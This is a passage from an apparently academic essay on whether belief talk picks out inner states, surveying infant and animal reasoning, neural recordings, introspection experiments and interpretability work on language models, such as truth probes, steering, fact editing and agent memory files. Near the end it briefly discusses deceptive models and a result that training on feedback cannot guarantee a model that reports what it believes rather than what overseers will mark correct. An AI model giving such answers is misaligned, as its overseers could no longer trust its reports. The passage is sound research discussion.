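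Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey designed a version with four cups to separate these possibilities. The experimenter hides one sticker in the first pair of cups and one in the second, then shows that one cup in the first pair is empty, so the other cup in that pair must contain a sticker. A child who only rules out the empty cup will treat the remaining three as equally likely and pick the certain one a third of the time, while a child who reasons by exclusion should always pick it.

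In her commentary, Carey reports that children of two and a half pick the certain cup half the time, which fits neither account. They do the same in a three-cup version, where one sticker goes into a cup on its own and they don't have to exclude anything. Her explanation is that they imagine one location for each sticker and treat it as fact, so two cups seem equally good to them even though one location is a guess. Chimpanzees also choose the certain cup half the time. An earlier experiment had suggested that chimpanzees do keep two possibilities in mind, because they pulled the ropes attached to both boxes when they could not see which one held the food.

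An African grey parrot called Griffin did much better and chose the certain cup on nearly every trial. Carey's explanation does not fit him. But he is only one bird, and he had years of training with English words, so he is not a clear case of reasoning without language.

The best evidence from infants comes from a study of twelve-month-olds. They saw a snake and a ball disappear behind a screen, then saw a cup scoop up one of them, but not which one. When the snake came out from behind the screen, the ball had to be in the cup. Infants looked longer if the cup held the snake. Their pupils had dilated before they saw what was in the cup, as adults' pupils do when they make the inference. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues take this as a sign that infants and adults perform the same computation.

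Carey replies that infants need only keep two object files and match them one by one with the objects they see, which requires no symbol for *or* or *not*. Luca Bonatti, who helped run the study, and two colleagues favour the view that infants have a language of thought, but they write that it is still unclear whether the infants represent "A or B", "maybe A, maybe B" or just an unknown object. So we can say that an infant believes the ball is in the cup, and predict what will surprise her, without knowing whether she reached this belief by logic. An ascription such as "she believes that it is in one cup or the other" is riskier, because the word "or" may correspond to nothing in her mind.

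### Structure without inner words

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues also cite mathematical models of how adults learn new concepts. Steven Piantadosi and colleagues taught people invented words such as "wudsy", which might mean the tallest object that is either blue or green. Models that built hypotheses from logical operators matched people's learning better than models that only compared new objects with old examples.

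Thomas Griffiths, Sreejan Kumar and Thomas McCoy, who work on such models, warn against inferring the format of thought from the models' success. The models describe which conclusions people tend to draw from limited data, and very different mechanisms can produce the same conclusions. For instance, one program might estimate a straight line by listing many possible lines and updating the probability of each, and a small neural network that only adjusts its weights can give the same answers.

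In *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, Chalmers separates two claims that are often conflated in these debates. He accepts that thoughts have sentence-like structure, so that the representation of Biden in "Biden is president" can reappear in "Biden is from Delaware", but he rejects Fodor's further claim that the brain computes directly on these word-like representations. A neural network computes with units that usually mean nothing on their own, although patterns across many units may combine as words do. Chalmers thinks the six properties support only the claim about structure. That claim is enough for a representationalist about belief, however the brain computes.

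### Who did what to whom

In 2015 Steven Frankland and Joshua Greene looked for such structure in the brain. Subjects in a scanner read sentences such as "The truck hit the ball" and "The ball hit the truck". These sentences contain the same words, but patterns of activity in part of the left temporal lobe differed according to who did what to whom. In a second experiment, one area carried information about who acted, and a neighbouring area about who was acted upon. Frankland and Greene compared these areas to the registers of a computer, which hold the current values of variables.

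Patterns in the larger region also predicted how the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, responded to sentences such as "The grandfather kicked the baby" and "The baby kicked the grandfather". So the roles may affect a later stage of processing, and not just be something an experimenter can calculate.

The decoding was only modestly better than chance, though, and each point in a brain scan averages the activity of a huge number of neurons. The subjects were also reading sentences, so the areas might be involved only in understanding language and not in wordless thought. In 2020 Frankland and Greene reported that part of the prefrontal cortex codes narrower combinations, such as the woman as *chaser*, which do not carry over to other verbs, so the brain may use both general and specific roles.

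### How many dimensions does a brain use?

Researchers who record from many neurons at once can ask how many dimensions their activity occupies, and what the extra dimensions are for. Suppose a monkey sees picture A or picture B and must press a button for A under rule 1 and for B under rule 2. Three of its neurons respond like this:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
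| **A, rule 1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | press |
| **B, rule 1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | wait |
| **A, rule 2** | 0 | 1 | 0 | wait |
| **B, rule 2** | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | press |

Suppose a later neuron adds up its weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. If it receives signals from neurons 1 and 2 only, no choice of weights will give the right responses. The totals for the two "press" cases always have the same sum as the totals for the two "wait" cases, so one pair cannot be entirely below the threshold while the other is entirely above it. Adding neuron 3, which responds only to a combination of picture and rule, makes the right responses possible. Neuron 1 plus neuron 2 minus five times neuron 3 gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 in the four cases. Neuroscientists call neuron 3's kind of response nonlinear mixed selectivity. Here it raises the number of dimensions from two to three.

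In a 2013 study of mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues had monkeys remember two of four pictures in order, which gives 12 possible sequences. There were two kinds of memory test, so the task had 24 conditions and the neural activity could have at most 24 dimensions. The estimated number of dimensions was close to that limit. It fell when the monkeys made mistakes, although the researchers could still tell from the neurons which pictures the monkeys had seen. The extra dimensions therefore seem to help the animal use its information correctly.

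In 2020 Silvia Bernardi and colleagues found that neural activity in monkeys can be high-dimensional and still have reusable parts. The monkeys learned the right responses to four pictures in two contexts. The right responses changed with the context, and no cue on the screen signalled the change. The researchers trained a classifier to read the context from neural activity in some combinations of picture and context, and tested it on others. In the table, a classifier trained on the two rows for picture A to tell the rules apart will rely on neuron 2, so it will also be right about picture B. Classifiers using activity from the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex generalised in this way. Simple classifiers could also learn a large share of the 35 ways to divide the eight combinations into two equal groups, which requires activity with many dimensions.

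Hristos Courellis and colleagues found similar geometry in people in 2024. They recorded single neurons in neurosurgical patients who had to work out a hidden rule. Neurons in the hippocampus represented the rule and other features of the task in separate, reusable directions, but only once the patients had learned to make the inference. The arrangement was much the same whether they learned by trial and error or after the experimenter told them the rule.

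So high-dimensional codes are compatible with propositional structure. A pattern that means "rule 2" regardless of which picture is shown at least resembles a constituent of a proposition. It is still much less than a proposition, because we cannot tell from the geometry whether the brain applies one representation to another as a predicate or could use the pattern in a new inference.

The number of dimensions found in brain activity depends on the experiment. An experiment with eight conditions cannot reveal hundreds of dimensions, and simple tasks can make brain activity look simpler than it is. When Carsen Stringer and colleagues showed mice 2,800 natural images in 2019, activity in the visual cortex spread over many dimensions, each accounting for slightly less of the variation than the one before. In 2024 Jason Manley and colleagues recorded up to a million neurons across the mouse cortex,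 and the number of dimensions kept growing with the number of neurons. But half of the variation lay in 16 dimensions, which were related to the animals' behaviour.

Churchland's four or five dimensions look far too few. Even if half the variation lies in 16 dimensions, a short description could miss much of what matters, because the amount of variation is a poor guide to importance. Neuron 3 accounts for only about 6% of the total variance in the table, but the monkey could not respond correctly without it. Whether belief ascriptions leave out anything that matters depends on what later stages of the brain do with the dimensions that vary little, and we can't tell that from these recordings.

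### Do people know why they did it?

Churchland supposed that the sentences people accept are projections of the states that drive them. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson gave a reason to doubt this in 1977. They asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. From left to right, the pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. No shopper mentioned position, and almost all denied that it had influenced them. In other cases, observers who only read a description of the situation often gave the same explanations as the people in it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of what they do, and rely on common ideas about what usually causes such behaviour.

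Ben Newell and David Shanks questioned this interpretation in 2014. Shoppers may examine the pairs from left to right and switch whenever the next pair seems at least as good. They would then tend to choose a pair on the right, even though they were comparing quality. Position would influence their choice only by setting the order in which they compared the pairs. On this account, the shoppers were wrong to deny that position made a difference, but not obviously wrong about what they were doing.

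In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested self-knowledge with a different method. They showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes they used a conjuring trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed at most about a quarter of these swaps. Many then explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by citing features that only the rejected face had. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had chosen wore none. The failure to notice such swaps is now called choice blindness.

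Such explanations cannot report the cause of the original choice. But they do not show that people usually make up their reasons, because the trick gave these people false evidence about what they had chosen. The result also depends on how researchers ask. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment, first helping some people recall in detail how they had chosen. These people noticed 80% of the swaps, compared with about a third without help. More recently, Adam Morris and colleagues used people's choices to estimate how much weight they gave to different features of the options, and found that people could report these weights fairly accurately.

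So people are unreliable about some causes of their behaviour, especially small influences they had no reason to notice, but they are not just guessing. Most of these experiments test explanations of the form "I did it because...". Someone can be wrong about why she chose the stockings on the right but correct that she believes they are the best. If Ann says she took her umbrella because she thought it was raining, the experiments give us some reason to doubt that this was why she took it, but much less reason to doubt that she thought it was raining.

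### The professor who is surprised

People sometimes act in ways that don't fit a belief they sincerely state. Schwitzgebel describes Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet her black students never look bright to her on the first day of term, and she is more surprised when one of them makes a clever remark than when a white student does.

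Schwitzgebel thinks that Juliet is somewhere in between believing in equality and not believing in it. She judges it to be true but does not live by it, so she has some of the dispositions to act, think and feel that go with the belief and lacks others. He thinks that simply saying she believes it, or that she doesn't, leaves out too much. On his dispositionalism, once we have described all her dispositions, there is no further fact about what she *really* believes.

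Dispositionalism accounts well for Juliet's case and for the information lost in any yes-or-no answer about her. But in a 2018 paper, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argued that it leaves the dispositions unexplained. For instance, the dispositions that go with believing that there is beer in the fridge usually appear and disappear together. A stored representation that they all depend on would explain why, but a list of dispositions would not.

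Louise Antony makes the related point in her commentary that a theory of belief should explain how beliefs combine with desires, since beliefs affect behaviour only together with desires, and that rules applying to inner sentences would explain this. Antony also mentions Lois Lane, who believes that Superman can fly and that Clark Kent cannot, without knowing that they are the same man. Lois is not irrational if she has two inner names for him. This is a good argument that she has two representations of him, but they need not be sentence-like, because two separate points on a map would also keep her beliefs separate.

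An experiment by Benedek Kurdi and Yarrow Dunham suggests that some quick reactions are more like beliefs, even though reactions like Juliet's may seem to come from mere association. People read that if they saw a green circle, they could conclude that someone called Ibbonif was trustworthy, and if they saw a purple pentagon, that he was malicious. One of the shapes then appeared. A test of how quickly they sorted his name with good and bad words showed attitudes that followed the shape they saw. Simple association should have left them neutral, since they had read both "trustworthy" and "malicious" together with his name. In another version, people read that a green circle would mean he was malicious, and then saw a different shape, from which nothing follows. Only those prone to the relevant logical mistake came to react negatively to him.

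If Juliet's reactions work this way, she may have two conflicting representations, one guiding her arguments and the other her surprise. But Ibbonif was a stranger, and an attitude formed in a few minutes may not work like one built up over a lifetime.

Schwitzgebel can accept all of this as an explanation of people's dispositions and still deny that believing consists in having such a representation. Chemists explain solubility by structure, but "soluble" does not name one structure, since salt dissolves into charged particles and sugar into whole molecules. Similarly, Rudolfo the alien could have beliefs even if nothing in his head resembled a human representation. The argument from explanation is a strong reason to think that human believers have inner representations, but a weaker reason to define belief by them.

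### Do the categories have to match?

Neuroscientists have tried to match everyday mental categories with parts of the brain, with mixed results. Dewhurst, in *Folk psychological and neurocognitive ontologies*, describes a region at the back of the left hemisphere that is active when people read words, think about what animals look like, or process visual or tactile information. Cathy Price and Karl Friston proposed calling its function "sensorimotor integration", a term people don't normally use to describe what someone is doing. Other researchers compared brain scans for five terms connected with self-control. They could not find distinct patterns for working memory, response inhibition and cognitive control, and suggested that these might be a single function.

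Such results would give an eliminativist new evidence against folk psychology only if each everyday category should have its own brain region. Even a firm believer in inner causes doesn't need to claim that, because a representation can be real and useful to an animal without having its own region. Bernardi's monkeys, for example, represented the context in more than one area, through patterns across many neurons that also carried other information.

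Dewhurst goes further and argues that folk psychology and neuroscience don't compete. Folk psychologists describe what whole people are disposed to do, while neuroscientists describe the mechanisms that make them do it. He thinks that when we say someone believes something, we mean only that she is likely to act as though it were true, and that no discovery about the brain could refute this. On his view, neuroscientists can replace folk categories in their own work while everyone else goes on using them.

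Different purposes do often call for different categories. A gardener can sort plants into flowers and weeds even though botanists don't recognise the distinction. But Dewhurst's account of what people mean seems to leave too much out. Juliet acts in some ways as though the races were equal and in other ways as though they were not, so we need to know which actions count towards what she believes. People also sometimes want to know more than what someone is disposed to do. Two of Alice's colleagues might agree about all her dispositions and still disagree about which of her two reasons made her go to the office.

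## Do language models contain states that count as beliefs?

If true ascriptions of belief describe inner states, a language model is one of the easiest places to look for those states, provided that it has beliefs at all. Researchers can read every number in the model, change any of them and run the same sentence again, whereas neuroscientists can record only a small part of what happens in a person's brain.

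A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. It turns each word into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer adjusts every word's list based on the earlier words, so the list for the full stop in "Paris is in France." carries information about the whole sentence. The list at a given layer is called an activation vector. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The vectors exist only while the model processes the text, so any standing belief about Paris would have to be in the model's weights, which normally stay fixed after training.

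### One number out of thousands

A linear probe calculates a score s from an activation vector h:

s = w·h + b.

The dot means we multiply each number in h by the corresponding number in w and add up the results. To train a truth probe, a researcher collects the vectors for many true and false sentences, then adjusts w and b until s is positive for most of the true sentences and negative for most of the false ones. Researchers call w a truth direction.

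The score is literally a one-dimensional projection of the state h, and b only shifts the zero point. States that differ only in directions perpendicular to w get the same score. A truth probe is therefore a working example of the kind of projection Churchland imagined, except that the researcher, rather than the system's own language areas, chooses it.

Suppose the vectors had only two dimensions, and a researcher trained a probe on sentences about cities and arrived at w = (1, 2) and b = 0:

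| Sentence | True? | h | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Paris is in France** | yes | (1, 2) | 5 |
| **Paris is in Japan** | no | (−1, −2) | −5 |
| **7 + 5 = 12** | yes | (1, −2) | −3 |
| **7 + 5 = 13** | no | (−1, 2) | 3 |

The probe classifies the sentences about cities correctly but gets both sums wrong. The vectors still contain the truth about both topics, since w = (1, 0) gives a score of 1 for both true sentences and −1 for both false ones. The researcher could not have learned from the sentences about cities that (1, 0) was the better direction, because both directions separate those sentences perfectly. Training on cities and sums together would have led to (1, 0).

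### Othello boards and penguins

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board, but it learned to produce legal moves. The researchers then trained probes to tell from its activation vectors whether each square was black, white or empty. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, report that the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

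A low error rate doesn't show that the model itself keeps track of the board, because the vectors might record only the list of moves and the probe might have learned to work out the board from that. So the researchers altered the vectors until the probe classified a black square as white. The model then produced moves consistent with a white disc there, which is good evidence that it was using information about the board. Li's probes were small neural networks, but Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a linear probe works well if it distinguishes the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's, instead of black from white. "The model represents this square as black" was therefore roughly right but did not quite match how the model stored the board.

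Other researchers looked inside models for a general representation of truth. Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) used no labelled sentences. They searched for scores that behave like probabilities, in that the scores for a sentence and its denial add up to 1. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) trained classifiers on labelled sentences such as "Penguins can fly" and got high accuracy, but their data contained no negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly". When the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested the classifiers on negated sentences, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, where guessing would get 50%. This happened even when the classifiers had trained on other negated sentences. Burns's method also proved fragile when they negated sentences.

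Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) had more success with linear directions, which worked across several topics and sentence structures. When they moved the vectors for a true sentence to the false side, the model tended to judge the sentence false. But the direction differed between sentences that say where a city is and sentences that say where it is not.

### Four standards

After criticising the early probes, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out what a better one would have to find. They propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

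1. Accuracy. The representation should be right about matters on which we would expect the model to be right, such as where Paris is.
2. Coherence. If the model strongly believes that Paris is in France, it should strongly disbelieve that Paris is not in France. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same score as "The dog is to the left of the cup".
3. Uniformity. The same method of reading the representation should work for cities, numbers and job applicants.
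4. Use. The model should rely on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to output.

Accuracy alone is a weak test because researchers can train a probe only on sentences whose truth nobody disputes. Among such sentences, the true ones are also the ones that are easy to verify online and that most Westerners believe, so a probe could be tracking any of these properties. Testing for coherence doesn't rule out the alternatives either, because what most Westerners believe is also fairly consistent.

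Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate use with a case much like Ann's. Someone tells a model that it is raining, that the model doesn't want to get wet, and that it can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model chooses the umbrella. A researcher then pushes the vector for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now chooses the newspaper, it was probably relying on that representation. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that use is hard to test in general, because what a system does depends on more than its beliefs. For example, a deceptive model needs true beliefs just as an honest one does, but it will say different things.

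Uniformity is the most doubtful of the four as a condition on belief. Nothing we know about Ann implies that her brain marks "It is raining" and "Seven is prime" as true in the same way. Herrmann and Levinstein grant that a model might track the truth piecemeal and in some sense have beliefs, though it would have no single belief-like representation. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. It matters most to a researcher who wants to find out what a model believes about a question whose answer she doesn't know.

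### How far does a truth direction reach?

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters. They used nine kinds of statement. Some give, negate or combine simple facts about cities. Others require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." The rest are calculations with one, two or three operations. The measure of success, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. It is 1 for a perfect probe, 0.5 for a useless one and 0 for one that always has them the wrong way round. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

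| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple facts, layers 4–10** | negated facts | about 0 |
| **One-step calculations, layer 25** | simple, negated and combined facts | 0.96 |
| **Counting over two cities** | counting over five cities | 0.57 |
| **Counting over five cities** | counting over five cities | 0.82 |
| **Two-step calculations** | three-step calculations | below 0.65 |

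Negated facts in the early layers behave like the sums in the two-dimensional example. At layer 7, a direction that reverses when the sentence contains "not" accounts for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and a direction unaffected by "not" accounts for about 10%. By layer 12 their shares are equal, and after that the second direction accounts for more. So whether a truth probe works on negated sentences depends partly on which layer the researcher probes. It may also depend on the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with models of up to 70 billion parameters. According to Poulis and colleagues, truth directions in that study carried over well to simple logical variations of a sentence, but less well to question-answering tests.

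The failure on longer calculations may only mean that a small model has not worked out the answer, in which case there is no judgement for a probe to find. This doesn't explain the failure on counting, where a probe trained on lists of five cities reaches 0.82, so the model does contain the information, but a probe trained on pairs of cities mostly misses it. Poulis and colleagues note that their harder statements are also longer, which may account for some of the difference.

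The truth direction also depends on the wording of the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, the direction became almost perpendicular to the original one. This could mean that there is no stable representation of truth. Alternatively, the two directions might reflect a difference between taking in a sentence and judging it, similar to the way people can read a sentence without considering whether it is true.

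Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, compared the directions that separate a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones on different tasks. For most pairs of tasks, the cosine between the two directions was below 0.5, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. The word "orthogonal" is a little strong for a threshold of 0.5, which is an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always have a cosine very close to 0, so a cosine anywhere near 0.5 would be a substantial overlap.

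In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on five kinds of truth, including truths of definition, logic, fiction and ethics, and on several kinds of lying. Probes trained on one kind often did poorly on another, but a probe trained on all of them did well. So there are both general and specialised truth directions, like (1, 0) and (1, 2) in the two-dimensional example. The angle between two probes also predicted almost perfectly (R² = 0.98) how well one would do on the other's topic, once the researchers adjusted for the fact that activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

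Language models seem to do worse on coherence than on uniformity. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) changed how statements were presented without changing their meaning, and the separation between true and false statements got worse with every probing method they tried. This happened even with models that usually answered correctly. A belief that Paris is in France should not depend on the phrasing, so either the model's state is less like a belief than its answers suggest, or the probes have picked up something closer to the wording.

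Herrmann and Levinstein left open whether a model's beliefs must also be stable over time. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how well a model's confidence in a statement holds up given the other things it believes. Average stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the definitions of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. The researchers then repeatedly challenged each model in conversation and compared statements in which it had been equally confident. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and topic, the model's confidence moved more on the less stable statements. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a different test. It counts some statements that are neither true nor false as true, then measures how many other statements the model stops treating as true. The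 model's judgements were steadier on familiar material.

Two statements can have the same probe score now and different scores after the same challenge, so a statement's score alone is not enough to predict how a challenge will change it. The researchers improved the prediction by adding facts about the model's other beliefs rather than about particular units, which a defender of folk psychology can accept.

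### Does the model use it?

A probe can read truth accurately from a direction that the model doesn't use. Suppose one unit has the value 1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones, plus random noise, and a second unit has only that noise. If the noise is 3, a true sentence gives (4, 3) and a false one gives (2, 3). The best probe subtracts the second unit from the first, which leaves 1 or −1 whatever the noise is. Half of this probe's weight is on a unit that carries no information about truth by itself, and later layers may use that unit for something unrelated. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) makes the general point that the best direction for reading a property is mathematically distinct from the direction along which the two groups of vectors differ.

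Researchers therefore test whether a model uses a direction by steering, which means adding a multiple of that direction to the activation vectors and observing what the model does. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found a correctness direction in Qwen2-7B from 200 questions and steered along it on 617 others. Outcomes differed by 9.1 percentage points between the strongest pushes in opposite directions. Steering along a random direction produced a difference of −0.8 points, no more than chance would produce. The effect of the correctness direction is real but modest, given that the 9.1 points compare the two extremes.

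*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. Pushing along a direction for refusal changed whether the models began by declining to answer, but pushing along a direction for correctness did little, and pushing backwards had much the same effect as pushing forwards. The few answers that changed were mostly ones the model had been uncertain about. The paper offers a good explanation, which is that a model can open any answer with a refusal, but a correct answer requires the particular fact, and no single direction contains all the facts.

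Steering towards correctness is therefore a poor test of belief. Making Ann feel surer of her answers would not teach her the capital of a country she had never heard of. Marks and Tegmark's experiment is a fairer test, because they changed how the model classified one sentence and checked whether its verdict on that sentence changed. Ying and colleagues found that specialised truth directions steer a model better than general ones. So the model may not rely mainly on the general direction, even though that direction is the most useful for reading beliefs.

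### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Truth directions concern how a model marks a sentence as true, but someone who wants to know whether its beliefs are functionally discrete has to look at single facts. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to find where GPT-J, an earlier language model, stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Chalmers describes their method, which is called causal tracing:

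1. Give the model "The Eiffel Tower is in" and record all the activation vectors. It answers "Paris".
2. Run it again with the vectors for "The Eiffel Tower" corrupted, so that it no longer answers "Paris".
3. Put back the original vectors in one place at a time, and see where this restores the answer "Paris".

The last layer affects the answer most because it produces the output. Certain activations in a middle layer come second. By adjusting the weights in that layer, the researchers could make the model answer "Rome" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is. The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome if they wanted to see the tower.

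This resembles Henry's forgetting where his keys are, in that one fact changed and some closely related answers changed with it. This can happen even if the fact doesn't have its own separate weights, as in the four-weight network.

But other related answers did not change. Given "Rome has a tower called", the edited model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The model also handled "cheese" and "fromage" separately, so an edit may apply to a word and not to what the word stands for. The researchers seem to have changed a one-way link from a phrase to a city, which is less than a belief about a tower. One could reply that the original belief was fine and the edit was incomplete, leaving the model, like Juliet, with conflicting information. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know whether the unedited model could also get from Paris to the tower, and whether it used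 the same weights to do so.

Even a perfect edit would meet only the first half of the demand for functional discreteness. Alice had two reasons to go to the office and went for only one of them. Editing doesn't show which of two stored facts a model used on a particular occasion, but causal tracing might. A researcher could ask a model a question that either of two facts would answer, then corrupt and restore the vectors associated with each fact. If the model had a back-up route to the answer, as Clouseau may have, removing the fact it had used might not change its answer. But the researcher could also examine the vectors along each route in the original run for signs of which one produced the answer.

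### Logging a system's thoughts

Chalmers proposes a much more ambitious aim, which he calls thought logging. A thought logger would take in facts about a system's computations, and about its surroundings where relevant, and produce a running list of the system's propositional attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move, and then the move. The list could not be complete, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. The logger could instead list only active attitudes, or answer queries about particular ones. Chalmers would also like the log to record reasons, by linking each attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it. A log of Alice's reasons would settle why she went to the office, if there is a fact about that.

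Chalmers decides what an inner state represents by looking at information, or what the state correlates with, and use, or what the state goes on to cause. Probes rely mainly on information and causal tracing mainly on use, while the Othello experiments combined the two. Chalmers thinks theories of content increasingly need both, because information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and use often leaves it unclear which of several contents a state has.

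Existing methods fall well short of a thought log. Researchers have to know which propositions to look for and usually have to train a probe for each one. Detecting concepts is also not enough, because a system in which the concepts of killing and of humans are both active might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". In 2024 Jiahai Feng and colleagues made some progress by training one probe for names, another for countries and a third to detect which name goes with which country. Together these probes could recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy" without a separate probe for every combination. This is also some evidence that the model's representations have reusable parts. But the method covers only belief-like states, and the probing methods that Chalmers reviews have no obvious extension to desires.

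Chalmers agrees with Paul and Patricia Churchland that "belief" and "desire" are crude terms. He expects researchers to refine or replace them, but thinks they will still need something similar. A complete account of a system's computations might predict everything it does, but people could hardly follow it, and it would miss generalisations and fail to explain why the system acted. He therefore introduces generalised propositional attitudes, some of which he expects to remain in use. These attitudes do not require a mind, and they include a mouse's map of its surroundings and a thermostat's goal.

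This forecast is plausible, but it doesn't answer Churchland's case against folk psychology. In 1981 he allowed that folk psychology's successor might describe the abstract organisation of cognition instead of neurons, and a theory of generalised attitudes could be such a successor. Whether we should say that beliefs turned out to be generalised attitudes or that generalised attitudes replaced them depends on how much of the old theory survives. Chalmers expects at least one part to survive in some form, the principle that a system tends to do what it takes to be a way of getting what it wants. If it does, the change would be more like the move from Newton's physics to Einstein's than like the abandonment of phlogiston.

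### Libraries and librarians

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for beliefs in a language model. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan argues that a basic model doesn't really know anything, because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, and people came to track the truth about at least some things because doing so helped. Similarly, a model may predict text better if it keeps track of what is true. They are right that Shanahan's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise. Their reply shows that models could have beliefs, but only evidence about particular models can show that any do.

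In 2024, Goldstein and Levinstein argued that language models have inner representations by the standards of all the main theories, including those that emphasise information, causal effects or a history of selection. But having beliefs and desires also requires stable dispositions to act, and they found the evidence for these inconclusive. Models sometimes behave in games as though they were carrying out a plan, but it is unclear whether their outputs are consistent enough to be explained by goals. At the time, people mostly used models to answer questions. Models that act on their own over longer periods provide more behaviour from which to judge whether they have such dispositions.

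Lederman and Mahowald (2024) begin *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* by defending the view that language models are like libraries. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to him only because the biographer did. They argue that even a language model's entirely new sentences can borrow their meaning in this way, since the model takes its words from human texts and combines them in ways that depend on those texts making sense.

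New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety in the French Revolution and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. This is plainly Robespierre, but presumably no human author ever used that name for him, so it can't have borrowed its reference from the training data. Lederman and Mahowald argue that it doesn't borrow its reference from the user's intentions either, because it would still refer to Robespierre if a random process had happened to produce the same prompt.

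The simplest explanation of what GPT-4 did is that it intended the name to stand for Robespierre. For an interpretationist, that is direct evidence that it had intentions, so anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that models have attitudes. The argument is valid, but it relies on a single good answer. It would be stronger if the model answered many more questions about Marion Starlight correctly and consistently. Someone persuaded by Block's machine example will still want to know how the model produced its answers, however good they are.

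Asking a language model what it believes can't settle whether it has beliefs. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, imagine developers who train a system to answer questions about the weather and reward it based on the answers they can check. A system that reports its beliefs will get full marks, and so will one that gives whatever answers the developers would mark as correct. The two may differ on questions the developers can't check. Friedl and colleagues prove that training with feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee the honest system, even if the feedback is always correct. So a model's confident assertion may reflect what it expects people to accept instead of what it believes.

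### A memory written in English

In some systems, though, a researcher can find the sentences themselves. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) discusses agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent has a file that records, in English, what it has observed and what it wants. A program picks out the entries that seem important and relevant, and a language model uses them to write a plan for the day. One agent started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It went around town inviting people and asking what they would like to do there, and added their suggestions to its plans.

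Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents have beliefs and desires on nearly every theory, and that "their language of thought is English". If an agent's file contains "The party starts at five", someone who says the agent believes that the party starts at five is quoting its stored state word for word. The entry is also functionally discrete in the first sense, because anyone can delete it without changing the rest of the file. Such entries also partly meet the second requirement. If Alice were such an agent and the program had selected only the entry about her research assistant, the entry about her e-mails could not have been her reason for going to the office. If it had selected both, we would still have to trace activity inside the network to find out which one was her reason.

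Such an agent believes more than its file contains. The language model's weights hold a great deal that nobody wrote down, such as that guests need to know where a party is, and the agent relies on this when it plans. An entry in the file also affects the agent only once the model reads it and turns it into activation vectors. If the model misread "five" as five in the morning and planned accordingly, it would be odd to insist that the agent believed what was written in the file. So the English sentence is a distinct cause of the agent's behavior, but the agent's beliefs also depend on how the network responds to that sentence.

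These agents also come unusually close to having a closed description in words. The language model's weights do not change, and a standard model keeps nothing from one run to the next. Given the same observations, the probabilities of what an agent does and writes next therefore depend only on its stored text. For most purposes an observer could ignore the thousands of numbers in each activation vector, because the model recalculates them from the text.

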